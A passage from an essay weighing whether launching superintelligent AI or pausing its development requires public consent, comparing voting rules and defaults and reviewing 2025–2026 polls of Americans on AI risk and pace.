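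A majority vote would be better than leaving the decision to a few companies, but it would not be equivalent to a patient's consent. If 60% of people chose to launch at a 20% risk, the other 3.2 billion would face that risk against their will. Nearly a third of humanity is under 18 and probably couldn't vote, although children have the most to gain from waiting. People not yet born couldn't vote either. Someone would have to represent both groups, and the choice of representative might decide the result.

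### Whether a pause needs consent too

An advocate of speed can reply that a pause is also imposed on people who never agreed to it. About 62 million people would die during a one-year pause, and some of them would have preferred to accept the risks of a launch.

Individual consent can't settle whether to launch an AI system or pause. If everyone could veto either option, both would be blocked, but one of them has to happen. Letting people veto only one option treats the other as the default, which is a choice of baseline.

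A simple majority vote between launching and waiting avoids the problem because it treats the options equally, unlike Häggström's solid majority (say, 60%).

| Share who want to launch | If a launch needs 60% support | If a pause needs 60% support |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Pause | Pause |
| 50% | Pause | Launch |
| 70% | Launch | Launch |

The default matters only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. In that case, there are two good reasons to make waiting the default. Voters who regret a pause can end it the following year, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. A launch also exposes people to a new danger, while a pause leaves them with diseases they already had. This second reason matters only to people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

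Both reasons weaken as a pause gets longer. Around a quarter of the people now alive would die during a 30-year pause, and ending it afterwards would not help them. A government that wanted to respect consent could require regular votes to renew the pause, so that voters could consider new evidence about the risk. A permanent ban would be harder to defend on these grounds, because it would bind people who never could vote on it.

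### What people say they would accept

Nobody has held a vote of this kind, but pollsters have asked Americans some related questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults, which the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence cited. Ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI according to 58% of respondents, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 24% agreed with both. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

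People were more receptive to medical benefits from a less powerful system. In the poll, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to build AI that could match skilled human experts. The two questions described different benefits, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the answers fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people can want better medicine without wanting superintelligence.

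*my hobby running deranged surveys*, an informal series of online polls, found a similar contrast. In one poll, 66% of Americans said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, while 14% said they would not. In another, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. If both results hold for the whole population, at least 41% of Americans want what Bostrom hopes superintelligence will provide but oppose building it. The samples were small, though, and some people who said yes to immortality may not have taken the question seriously.

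Two polls from September 2026 came closer to asking about a trade-off. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the results of a survey of Americans that Public First conducted for Politico. In that survey, 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk in order to lead. On a separate question, 48% supported pausing work on more advanced systems because today's AI is already advanced enough, and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. That wording may have favoured a pause by suggesting that people would lose little by waiting. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

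In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. These results are strong evidence of unease about the present pace, but weaker evidence of how long people would want to wait. The poll also leaves out the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States.

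In the questions these sources report, pollsters didn't ask people the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept, or tell them how many people would die during a delay. The polls therefore can't show whether Häggström is right that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000. A better question would give both sides of the choice, such as a launch today with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or a launch in ten years with a 7% chance, with about 620 million people dying of other causes in the meantime. Pollsters should also test a version worded in terms of lives saved, since Tversky and Kahneman's experiment suggests that the wording could change the answer.

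Existing polls cast doubt on self-interest as a guide to what people want. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be the most eager for an early launch. But in Bryson Gillette's poll, the 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were older than average, and 45% of them were 55 or over. The 16% who supported it were younger, and 39% of them were under 35. Bostrom warns in a footnote that people's stated preferences may not match their narrow interests. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, or might think AI is more dangerous than Bostrom does. Either would be a reason to ask her before launching a superintelligence on her behalf.
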